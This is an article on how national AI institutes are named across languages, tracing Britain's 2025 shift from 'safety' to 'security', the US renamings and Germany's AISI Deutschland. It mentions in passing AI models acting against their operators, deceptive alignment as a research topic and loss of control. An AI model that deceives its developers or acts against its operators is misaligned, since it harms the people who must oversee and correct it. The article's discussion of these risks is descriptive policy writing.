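# Safety and Security in Other Languages: How National AI Institutes Are Named

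## The English distinction and the renamings of 2025

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of national AI policies, the British institute became the model for similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Most of these bodies took an English name containing "safety". In February 2025 the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. In June 2025 the US government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute without adding "security".

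In German, Spanish and Chinese, one everyday word usually covers both "safety" and "security", so literal translations of the old and new British names can be identical, even though the change looks like a change of subject in English. French, Japanese and Korean have more than one word, but those words divide the meanings differently from the English pair. Governments that work in these languages have had to name their own AI bodies in the local language and, in most cases, again in English. How much the British change could affect those names depends first on what "safety" and "security" mean in English, where usage separates the two less clearly than the renaming suggests.

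### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from harm that nobody intends, such as the harm from a stuck valve or a program that misreads a sensor, and "security" for protection from intended harm, such as sabotage or theft. If a chemical tank bursts because of rust, that is a safety failure. If it bursts because an intruder changed the pressure settings, that is a security failure, though the harm can be the same. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical and electronic equipment, defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *The Terminological Analysis Method SemAn and its Implementation* (Ladkin, Lou and Schnäpp, 2023) analyses that definition phrase by phrase, and none of the phrases mentions a culprit.

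The distinction is still useful because safety and security require different work. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails and design for that rate, while a security engineer faces an opponent who looks for weak points and changes plans when someone fixes one. The two aims sometimes conflict. For example, a fire exit that anyone can open makes a building safer in a fire but easier to rob.

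studiumdigitale's *Security Culture*, a University of Frankfurt blog post by an English-speaking newcomer to Germany, explains the everyday contrast well. In English, a "security risk" always implies that somebody might break a rule, whereas a wet floor is unsafe even though nobody has broken one.

Outside engineering, English speakers observe this distinction loosely. The standard definition of "food security", from the World Food Summit of 1996, concerns everyone's physical and economic access at all times to adequate, safe and nutritious food. Drought and poverty threaten that access at least as much as any enemy does. The University of Pittsburgh's *Keyword* entry on "security" suggests that the phrase may have been a deliberate provocation, claiming for ordinary people a word that states and banks had made their own. The encyclopedia entry *Security* includes illness and accidents among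 the dangers that "security" can mean freedom from, although engineers assign accidents to safety. "Safety" can also cover deliberate harm, since "public safety" in American usage includes policing, which deals largely with deliberate crime.

"Safety" and "security" also overlap in AI policy. The British institute already studied deliberate misuse when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons as one of the risks it was there to tackle. Journalists use the two words interchangeably. Roll Call's June 2026 headline, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), used "security" for the American institute, while an Associated Press story that November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), used "safety" for the same office.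 Its official name contained neither word on either date.

The history of the two words explains part of the overlap. "Safety" came into English from Old French in the Middle Ages and goes back to Latin *salvus*, "unharmed". "Security" goes back to Latin *securus*, "free from care". The University of Pittsburgh entry dates "security" in English to the sixteenth century, when it meant assurance or calmness and could also mean culpable complacency, a meaning that survives in "a false sense of security". By the end of that century it could mean the safety of the state against threats of any kind. In the eighteenth century people began to use it for the means of protection, such as prisons and courts, and in the twentieth for secret state activity and the protection of computers.

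That entry cautiously argues that the viewpoint of states and financial institutions came to dominate the word's meaning. If so, the political contrast between "safety" and "security" has less to do with the presence of an attacker than the engineers' definition implies. It also concerns whose protection comes first and who decides what counts as a danger. Both the engineers' contrast and the political one were relevant when a British minister renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

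### Disagreement among specialists

The engineering definition is only one of several that specialists use. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) observe in *The SEMA referential framework* that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably with context. They regard this as a serious problem in protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids, where people from many disciplines have to work on one system. A misunderstanding at the design stage wastes time and money, and it can leave a risk uncovered because each team believes the other is responsible for it.

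Their framework takes its name from two contrasts, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. Some specialists distinguish the terms by the direction of harm, using "safety" when a system endangers its surroundings and "security" when the surroundings endanger the system. Others go by intention, using "safety" for accidents and "security" for malicious acts. An accidental leak at a nuclear plant is a safety problem by both criteria, and an attack on a bank's computers is a security problem by both, so people can work together for years without noticing that they mean different things.

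With AI the criteria come apart, as four simple cases show.

| Case | By direction of harm | By intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's unreleased model | Security | Security |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon | Safety | Security |
| A model acts against its operators' instructions and does damage | Safety | Unclear |

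The British institute has concentrated on the kind of risk in the third case. People who define the terms by direction can correctly call this work AI safety, since the harm flows out of the system into the world, while those who define them by intention can correctly call it security. The fourth case is harder, because the definition by intention assumes that only human intentions are involved.

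Formal standards have not cleared this up. Ladkin and colleagues worked on more than 450 terms from IEC documents on functional safety and cybersecurity, 60 to 70 of which had more than one definition. One series of cybersecurity standards defines an "asset" both as something of value to an organisation and as something of value to the industrial control system. An IEC advisory group is working on a common definition of "risk". Confusion over terms can have serious consequences. Ladkin and colleagues point to the trial of Seema Misra, whom an English court jailed for fraud in the Post Office Horizon affair after arguments about what technical terms implied for the behaviour of software. She won her appeal in 2021.

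So a word can need translation between two professions that share a language. This is the main subject of *Translations of Security*, a 2022 security studies book by Berling, Gad and colleagues. They use "translation zone" for a point where different ways of talking about unwanted futures meet and people from different professions or cultures negotiate new meanings. An AI institute is such a point almost by design, since it brings machine-learning researchers together with intelligence officials and biologists.

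### How languages divide the ground

The languages in the coming sections fall into four patterns, and one language can show more than one of them.

- One word covers both safety and security. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* work this way, as do Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*.
- Two words exist, but they do not match the English pair. French *sûreté* and *sécurité* each overlap with both English words, and the division between them changes from one field to another.
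- Separate words exist for safety, for protective or information security, and for national security. Korean has *anjeon*, *boan* and *anbo*. Japanese builds its term for national security, *anzen hoshō*, on *anzen*, the word for safety.
- Speakers borrow the English word. Japanese *sēfuti*, from "safety", is a loanword that can stand beside the native term.

Dictionaries make the first pattern look like simple addition, with *Sicherheit* meaning "safety" plus "security". *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter in a volume on how speakers of different languages talk about danger, tests that kind of assumption for English, German and Chinese. It uses the natural semantic metalanguage, which describes meanings without using one language's concepts to define another's. The analyst paraphrases each word using only a small set of simple words, such as "someone", "do", "happen", "want"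 and "bad", which the method's developers believe have counterparts in every language.

As a made-up example, one could paraphrase a safety worry as "something bad can happen to people in this place", and a security worry as "someone can do something bad to people in this place, because this someone wants to do it". The first uses "happen" where the second uses "do" and "want", a difference that a German or Chinese reader can check without knowing the English nouns. The chapter's own analysis also draws on large text collections, including two Chinese ones from universities in Beijing, so its paraphrases have to fit how people actually use the words.

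The chapter's main finding is that these words differ in meaning across the three languages more than many people would expect, and that the differences are related to culture. It contrasts English "security" with "safety" and analyses the uses that involve countries separately. It also identifies two distinct senses of Chinese *ānquán*. If this is right, it is a mistake to treat the German and Chinese words as interchangeable merely because each covers both English words. However, an analyst's judgement still shapes each paraphrase, even with text collections as a check, and linguists disagree about whether the simple words used in the paraphrases are universal.

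People can draw distinctions that their language does not mark with separate nouns. Germans distinguish accidents from attacks, although German has one noun for protection from both. The work of Ladkin and colleagues is evidence of this, since the three worked in Germany on definitions that a German project had gathered from functional-safety standards and from cybersecurity standards. Engineers there keep the two subjects apart with compound nouns, adjectives, borrowed terms or context. English speakers do the same where English lacks separate nouns. For example, "national security" and "computer security" share a noun where Korean has two, but English speakers do not confuse them.

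A missing word does change how much a speaker can leave open. Anyone who names an institute in English has to choose "safety" or "security", use both, or avoid both. In German one noun is enough, and a writer who wants to narrow its meaning has to add something. A ten-page strategy has plenty of room for that addition but an institute's name has hardly any, so differences between languages matter more for names than for policy texts. The Frankfurt blogger suspected that the single word also affects how Germans hear it. That is possible, but it was an outsider's guess, and word meanings alone cannot confirm it.

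### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release that day, said the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and it would also cooperate with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

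In the same release, Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later, on 24 February, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He repeated that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus and added that it met public expectations of such a body, but he offered no evidence for the second claim. He pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He wrote that other programmes in his department were still responsible for work on bias and discrimination. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

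The end of the letter fits badly with a narrow reading of "security". Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Risk from the models themselves is the fourth case in the table above, and researchers had discussed it for years as a matter of AI safety. A written statement of the same date, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), contains the same passage and adds that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. Kyle also said in the statement that the new name described priorities the team had always had.

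That was largely true for weapons and cyber-attacks, but not for the social effects of AI. Meyer, a journalist at *Fortune*, pointed out that the institute had explicitly dealt with the manipulation of public opinion and with bias in AI systems for transport and the emergency services. The previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given it that task, and it had invited grant applications on these subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Meyer that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In his letter, Kyle partly answers this concern by naming the programmes that were to deal with bias, but it is unclear whether those programmes could replace the work of a well-staffed testing institute.

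Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared concerned with AI escaping human control. Kyle contradicted this in his letter within two weeks, and in July 2026 the OECD still listed deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, among the institute's research subjects.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected on different grounds. She welcomed the signs that the institute might examine military and intelligence uses of AI, since advanced models have security weaknesses and attackers can extract sensitive data from them. But she worried that "under the banner of security" officials would apply superficial checks and clear such systems before they were ready. She called for independent, safety-critical evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership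 with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. Khlaaf was in effect using "safety" in the strict engineering sense, as the standard that a security system must itself meet.

People who discussed the renaming in English disagreed about what it meant. Ministers presented it as a better description of the same work. Birtwistle took it as a sign that the institute's remit was shrinking. The OECD entry describes a "broader mandate" that includes both safety and security, though it misdates the change to January 2025. The government's own documents support the more modest conclusion that the institute gained a team on crime and closer ties with defence, gave up its work on bias, and kept the rest. A translator would therefore have found no settled English meaning for the new word. The abbreviation did not need to change, because AISI fits both names.

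### The United States: neither word

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST told its staff and partners that the centre would stay inside the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

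Although the American centre's name does not include the word "security", Lutnick charged it with developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and with helping industry to write voluntary standards. The British and American bodies stayed closer in their actual work than their names suggest. From the names alone, a reader would think that Britain had moved towards security and that the United States had moved away from the whole subject.

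The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order directing federal departments and agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some still wrote "AI". By 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name without "safety", "security" or "artificial intelligence". NIST uses this name on the centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and used it in a call for public comment on 24 November, *Towards Best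 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The current list of tasks on the centre's page uses the word "security" but not "safety". It includes measuring the security of AI systems, testing for capabilities that threaten national security, and looking for backdoors in foreign models.

One project has outlasted all three names. Scale AI signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The first result, released in October 2026, was a test of 600 chemistry questions meant to measure how much AI models help people with work that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with, so the project was intended as security work even though it began at an institute named for safety.

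### The network loses "Safety Institutes"

The national institutes also have a common forum, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, they called themselves "AI safety institutes and offices" and promised to encourage a common understanding of AI safety around the world. Within seven months, Britain and the United States, which had set up the first such institutes, had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

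The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Some accounts date the change to February 2026, but the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, reports that a meeting in San Diego the week before had confirmed the new name and that Britain, a member, had become the network's coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), a news report from the same day, refers to a statement the British institute issued on Monday, 8 December.

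The February date probably comes from NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published on 13 February. NIST used the network's new name there when presenting the first joint list of testing practices, but did not announce a name change. It also credited the founding of the network in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which did not have that name until June 2025.

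The members presented the change as a matter of focus. The British institute, AISI, wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the network had turned to strengthening the science behind AI testing. The new name is also easier to translate, an advantage the members did not mention. "Measurement", "evaluation" and "science" have close equivalents in all the network's languages, but "safety" does not, and "security" would have caused the same problem.

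The members did not rename themselves to match. In the summer of 2026, after a meeting in Seoul, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed a Singapore AI Safety Institute, a Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and a French institute with "Evaluation and Security" in its English name. The same page abbreviates the network's name as NAAIMES. Japan's institute kept using an older name for the network.

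| Body | First name | Later names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (14 February 2025) |
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by late October 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

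### A test sentence

Translating the sentence "The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" into each language, as literally as that language allows, shows whether the British institute's old and new names still differ.

In a language with one word for both safety and security, a literal translation gives the institute the same name before and after the change. The translator then has to keep the English names, add an explanation, or use a narrower term. The obvious narrower term is the one for cybersecurity, which would mislead because Kyle's reasons for the new name also included biological weapons and fraud. In a language with two words that do not match the English pair, a literal translation does show a change, but perhaps not the one Kyle announced. A Korean translator has to choose between a word for protective security and a word for national security, which Kyle did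 not have to do in English. Either word would fit his letter, which covers both threats to the nation and ordinary crime. A loanword can preserve the contrast if readers know the English words well enough to recognize it.

The sentence tests only names. An institute can change its work without changing its name, and the British institute kept most of its work when it was renamed. A newspaper in Berlin or Seoul also might not use a literal translation. The American change needs no such test, because "standards" and "innovation" are easy to translate and a reader in any of these languages can see that "safety" has been dropped.

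## Germany: one word, and an English name with two

Germany had no AI safety institute when Britain and the United States renamed theirs in 2025. In June 2026 the German government decided to create one, and it began work in Berlin on 31 August. German journalists could call it a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (*KI* is short for *künstliche Intelligenz*, artificial intelligence) without settling whether it was for safety, security or both, because *Sicherheit* can mean either. Anyone naming it in English had to choose, and German associations and news services chose differently from one another that June. By most accounts, the institute opened with both words in its English name.

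### What *Sicherheit* covers

The adjective *sicher* comes from Latin *securus*, as English "security" does, but German speakers use it far more widely than English speakers use "secure". A bridge that will not collapse is *sicher*, and so are a vault that burglars cannot open and a person who has no doubts. "Sind Sie sicher?" means "Are you sure?" The noun *Sicherheit* means safety, security or certainty. *Mit Sicherheit* usually means "certainly", and *Rechtssicherheit* is legal certainty, the ability to predict how courts and authorities will apply the law.

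*Sicherheit* can also mean certainty, which can cause trouble in translations about AI. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the Federal Network Agency, took on a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany in July 2026. In its English announcement, the agency credits the Act with "greater transparency and security in the use of this technology". The passage is about clear rules for companies and authorities and doesn't mention attackers. The German text probably has *Sicherheit* here, which a German reader could take to mean that the technology will do less harm, or that people will know which rules apply when they use it. The English "security" doesn't convey either meaning very well.

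Context usually makes the meaning clear. *Sicherheit* means safety in *Sicherheitsgurt* (seat belt) and security in *Sicherheitslücke* (a flaw that hackers can exploit). At the start of an institution's name, it tends to mean security, as in *Sicherheitsrat* (the United Nations Security Council) and *Sicherheitsbehörden* (the police and intelligence services). A German who hears of a *Sicherheitsinstitut* for the first time might therefore think of security before safety, although the grammar allows both.

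### How Germans separate the senses

Specialists who need a narrower meaning usually add something to the noun. German forms compounds freely, and several have become fixed technical terms.

| German term | Usual English | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Betriebssicherheit* | Operational safety | A press injures the worker who operates it |
| *funktionale Sicherheit* | Functional safety | An emergency stop fails when someone needs it |
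| *Verkehrssicherheit* | Road safety | A badly marked junction causes collisions |
| *Informationssicherheit* | Information security | An intruder copies or alters confidential files |
| *Angriffssicherheit* | Security against attack | A system gives way to a deliberate attack |

Most of these terms name what needs protection, and convention determines the kind of danger meant. People associate *Informationssicherheit* with hackers, but it also fails when a fire destroys a firm's only copy of its records. Only *Angriffssicherheit*, the rarest term in the table, refers directly to the attacker. A German who says *Betriebssicherheit* therefore excludes most security questions by convention, much as an English speaker does with "road safety".

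Two fields in Germany distinguish safety from security, each with its own terms. Nuclear regulators use *Sicherheit* for protection from accidents and *Sicherung*, a noun from the same root, for protection from sabotage and theft. In aviation, *Flugsicherheit* is flight safety and *Luftsicherheit* is protection from hijackers and bombers, while *Flugsicherung* is air traffic control rather than security. AI policy has not yet settled on its own pair of terms.

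Computer specialists often use the English words "Safety" and "Security" instead, capitalized as German spelling requires for nouns. On 1 September 2026, the technology news service heise online posted the headline *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026), the rest of which reports that Germany is catching up on "AI Safety". The post is tagged "#Security". heise evidently saw no need to explain "AI Safety", which has become the name of a research field in German as in English.

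A writer can also distinguish safety from security without a separate noun for each. The photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), a regional newspaper's report on the opening, describes the institute's work with two questions: how reliably does an AI system function, and how can people best protect it from attack and misuse? An engineer would class reliability as safety and protection from attack as security. The caption puts both under the one name *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, and readers can still tell them apart.

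On its own, the compound *KI-Sicherheit* can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". In a Bundestag paper of July 2025, members of the German parliament called for special attention to the legal treatment of AI systems that can modify themselves, and for permanent monitoring of the effects of autonomous AI on fundamental rights. An English translator would readily render *KI-Sicherheitsforschung* as "AI safety research" in a text about such systems, but as "AI security research" in a paper about stolen models.

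### The test sentence in German

"The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" translates word for word into German as *Das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut ist jetzt das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. Readers can't see what changed, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. German writers have generally kept the British names in English, sometimes adding in brackets that the AI Security Institute used to be a "Safety Institute". This works for readers who know both English words, but others can see only that the name changed.

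The German name can be read in two ways. *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* can mean an institute for *KI-Sicherheit* or a *Sicherheitsinstitut* that deals with AI. Die Zeit's headline *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) uses the second reading, a "*Sicherheit* institute for artificial intelligence", which is closer in feeling to the *Sicherheitsrat*. The dpa-AFX report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) uses the short compound but also refers to an institute for "the *Sicherheit* of artificial intelligence", which means that the AI has to be *sicher*.

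German prepositions can also distinguish the safety or security of AI (*Sicherheit von KI*) from protection against it (*Sicherheit vor KI*). Some specialists draw a similar distinction based on whether a system is in danger from its surroundings or is a danger to them. The prepositions don't express the reason for the British renaming, which Peter Kyle explained mainly by deliberate threats. German has no equally short way to add intention to an institute's name, and *KI-Angriffssicherheitsinstitut* would be correct but cumbersome.

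### An earlier case: the aerospace centre

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) translated the same compound before the national institute existed. Its *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* appears in English on DLR's page *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, which uses both "safety" and "security" where the German name has only *Sicherheit*.

The English name suits the institute's work. The institute develops methods, algorithms and computing environments for AI at its two sites, in Sankt Augustin and Ulm. It describes its focus as safe AI that complies with standards, cybersecurity in shared data and service systems, and support for autonomous mobility and logistics. The English page also uses the phrase "safety and security requirements", where German would need only *Sicherheitsanforderungen*. Aerospace engineers are likely to insist on both words in English, because flight safety and aviation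 security are separate fields with separate rules.

DLR's English name shows that a German organisation can arrive at "Safety and Security" just by translating *Sicherheit*, without making a political point about either word. The German noun covers both meanings, and the institute's staff work on both. "AI Safety Institute" would have left out the work on cybersecurity, and "AI Security Institute" would have left out the work on standards for safe systems, so using both words is the cautious choice.

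The similar names of two German institutes have caused confusion. The aerospace centre's Institute for AI Safety and Security develops technology for its own fields of research, whereas the national AI Safety and Security Institute assesses advanced models for the government. Their German names, *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* and *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, are just as easy to mix up.

### Proposals under both English labels

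Germany had supported the idea of national institutes since May 2024, when it endorsed a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul. The statement gave such bodies the task of research, testing and guidance "to advance AI safety", according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report by legal researchers (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Germany decided to set up its own institute more than two years later. By then Britain had renamed its institute, the best-known example.

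KIRA, a German non-profit centre concerned with the risks and effects of AI, has an entry titled *AI Security Institute* in the parliament's lobby register. It dates from 26 March 2025, less than six weeks after Kyle announced the new British name. KIRA asks the government to create an "AI Security Institute (AISI)" on the international model. It wants an independent scientific institute, without regulatory powers, that deals with AI-supported threats to national security. The description is in German, but the title gives the institute's name only in English.

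A group of researchers preferred "Safety". *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, published by CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI, presents their detailed concept for a "German AI Safety Institute", or DAISI. Three of them, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and the others come from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a German centre for information security. Baum warned against building another centre that would fragment the field further. He wanted an umbrella organisation connected to standards bodies, AI companies, German industry, universities and the relevant authorities.

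Pralle and colleagues mention a group of researchers, probably this one, who proposed a broad design in October 2025. If so, this group chose "Safety" eight months after Britain had dropped it. Two of its members work at an information security centre, so they almost certainly knew "Security" was an option. "AI safety" was the established name of the research field, and the acronym DAISI would have worked with either word.

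### June 2026: one decision, several English names

The immediate reason for the German decision was cybersecurity. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, traces the wider public interest to a debate about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and its possible use in cyberattacks on Germany's financial system. Anthropic had warned that the model could find weaknesses in operating systems and had delayed its release. The German government at first had no access to it.

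On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council (*Nationaler Sicherheitsrat*) approved the new institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which his coalition set up in 2025 to respond to crises and threats. The next day, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) reported in German that the *Sicherheitsrat* had decided to set up a *Sicherheitsinstitut*. Because both words contain *Sicherheit*, a reader of that sentence has no reason to think of two subjects.

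*Germany to set up AI safety institute* (DPA, 2026), the German news agency's first English report on the decision, uses both English words for *Sicherheit*. In it, a National *Security* Council approves an AI *safety* institute. "Security Council" has been the standard English for *Sicherheitsrat* since the founding of the United Nations, so the translator had to use "security" there. The institute had no standard English name yet, and "AI safety institute" was the generic term for such bodies.

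DPA's longer report that day, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), defines AI security as protection against cyberattacks and AI safety as ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity. The institute was to deal with both, although the headline mentions only "safety". These definitions are narrower than the engineers'. They would exclude a chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice, which is neither a cyberattack nor a danger to humanity. But the report shows that German journalists knew the English distinction and expected the institute to cover both parts of it.

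Bitkom used "AI Security Institute" and the abbreviation DE-AISI in a German text that also uses *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, an English article from a German technology site, has "Safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*, from the German security industry's trade press, used "security" for the new German body but still called the British model the "AI Safety Institute" sixteen months after it was renamed.

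In *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobby register entry of 29 June, the KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, asks for a national "AI Safety Institut", a name that is half English and half German. It says Germany must prepare for cyberattacks that AI has made technically possible. The association also wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for detecting, analysing and repelling such attacks. Almost any specialist writing in English would call all of this security.

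| Who | Date in 2026 | English label for the institute | Purpose or subject emphasised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPA | 9 June | AI safety institute | Cyberattacks and models dangerous to humanity |
| Bitkom | 9 June | AI Security Institute (DE-AISI) | Opportunities and risks of AI, exchange with foreign institutes |
| Euro Security | 9 June | Centre of excellence for AI security | New security concerns from generative AI |
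| The Decoder | June | "Safety" in the headline, "Security" in the text | Effects of advanced models on cybersecurity |
| KI Bundesverband | 29 June | AI Safety Institut | Preparation for AI-aided cyberattacks |

All of them meant the same institute, or at least the same kind. Nobody in this group seems to have argued publicly for one English word over the other. The German debate was about the institute's tasks, funding and independence, and writers took the English label from whatever model they had in mind or used it out of habit.

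### AISI Deutschland

The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, dpa-AFX reported. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), an article on the city's business website, why.berlin, that draws on the federal government's announcement, gives the name as "AISI Deutschland" and describes it as the "AI Safety and Security Institute". Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), a security firm's summary of the digital ministry's announcement, also explains AISI as short for "AI Safety and Security Institute".

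Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree with each other and with Pralle and colleagues, who use the same long form with the abbreviation DE-AISI. None of the three gives a reason for the double name. In their headlines, why.berlin and Fame Systems dropped the second noun and shortened the name to "AI Safety Institute".

"AISI Deutschland" avoids the problem because it joins an English abbreviation to the German name of the country and contains no form of *Sicherheit*. A German abbreviation would begin with KI. The abbreviation AISI has only one S, although the long English form, "AI Safety and Security Institute", has two nouns beginning with that letter. The founders kept the four letters that the British institute uses, which makes the German body easy to recognise abroad. In October, parliament's news service combined the two languages in the title *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts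 AISI* (Bundestag, 2026), where *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* explains the abbreviation to German readers.

The name has not replaced the alternatives in English. Wählisch still wrote "AI Security Institute" on 3 September. On 23 September, the AI & Data Summit in Berlin held a panel whose title also left out "Safety", *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026). The speakers included a deputy director from the British institute and representatives of the two agencies that were building AISI Deutschland: the vice-president of the Federal Network Agency and a department head from the federal cybersecurity office.

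The institute is still provisional. It is a "virtual" institution that relies on existing staff at the two agencies, and Pralle and colleagues report that its legal form and permanent location are undecided. Saarland and Bavaria had both campaigned to host it, but the government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. In late October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's news service.

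### Two agencies, two English words

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles the institute's cybersecurity work, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. Pralle and colleagues put "security" and "safety" in quotation marks when describing this arrangement, which suggests that the ministries themselves used the English terms. According to DPA, the BSI had carried out Germany's tasks in this area before the decision.

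At first sight, the arrangement is good evidence that a distinction can survive in a language without separate nouns for it. The government divided the work roughly as English distinguishes "safety" from "security" and gave each part to a different agency. Nobody reported difficulty understanding who does what.

The agencies' existing roles could also explain the division of work. The BSI is a cybersecurity office, so it was the obvious choice for the cybersecurity work. The rest suited the Federal Network Agency, which had just become the main authority for the AI Act, a law that borrows much of its method from European product safety law. Fame Systems adds that the institute, with these two agencies at its core, answers to both the digital ministry and the interior ministry. Officials could have divided the work by existing responsibilities and added the English labels afterwards.

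The agencies' own English supports this reading, because neither keeps strictly to the word the institute assigns to it. The Federal Network Agency, which has the "safety" part, credits the AI Act with more "security". The BSI, which has the "security" part, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI has entered "safety-relevant fields such as autonomous driving", and then promises requirements and tests so that AI applications are "secure". The BSI's English name also varies. The page translates *Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* literally as "Federal Office for Security in Information Technology", while the more common form is "Federal Office for Information Security".

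Theft of an unreleased model plainly belongs to the BSI, and a chatbot's dangerous medical advice would go to the Federal Network Agency if the institute took it up at all. A criminal's use of a chatbot to help make a biological weapon is harder to classify. Britain treats this as a security matter, and it is a central concern of the London institute named for security. In the German arrangement "security" means cybersecurity, so the case would presumably fall under "safety more broadly", even though someone intends the harm.

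Loss of control, where a model acts against the people who run it, does not clearly belong to either agency. According to why.berlin, the two examine leading models together, paying attention to cyber risks and increasingly to loss of control. At the launch, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt, whose ministry is responsible for the BSI, stressed that AI must stay controllable. Researchers would normally call that a safety concern, but here the minister on the security side raised it. Having one word for both may even help, since Dobrindt could speak of *Sicherheit* without claiming the Federal Network Agency's responsibilities.

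Germany does preserve the distinction between safety and security, but it relies on two agencies and a pair of borrowed English words to label them. It also draws the boundary in a different place from where Kyle drew it in London. The German arrangement is weak evidence about whether *Sicherheit* alone would have been enough, because the officials and journalists involved all knew the English words.

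### Did the label go with the mandate?

When Britain's institute changed "safety" to "security" in its name, it also narrowed its remit by dropping its work on bias. If the two words were linked to remit in the same way in Germany, people who wrote "Security" would have wanted a narrower institute than people who wrote "Safety".

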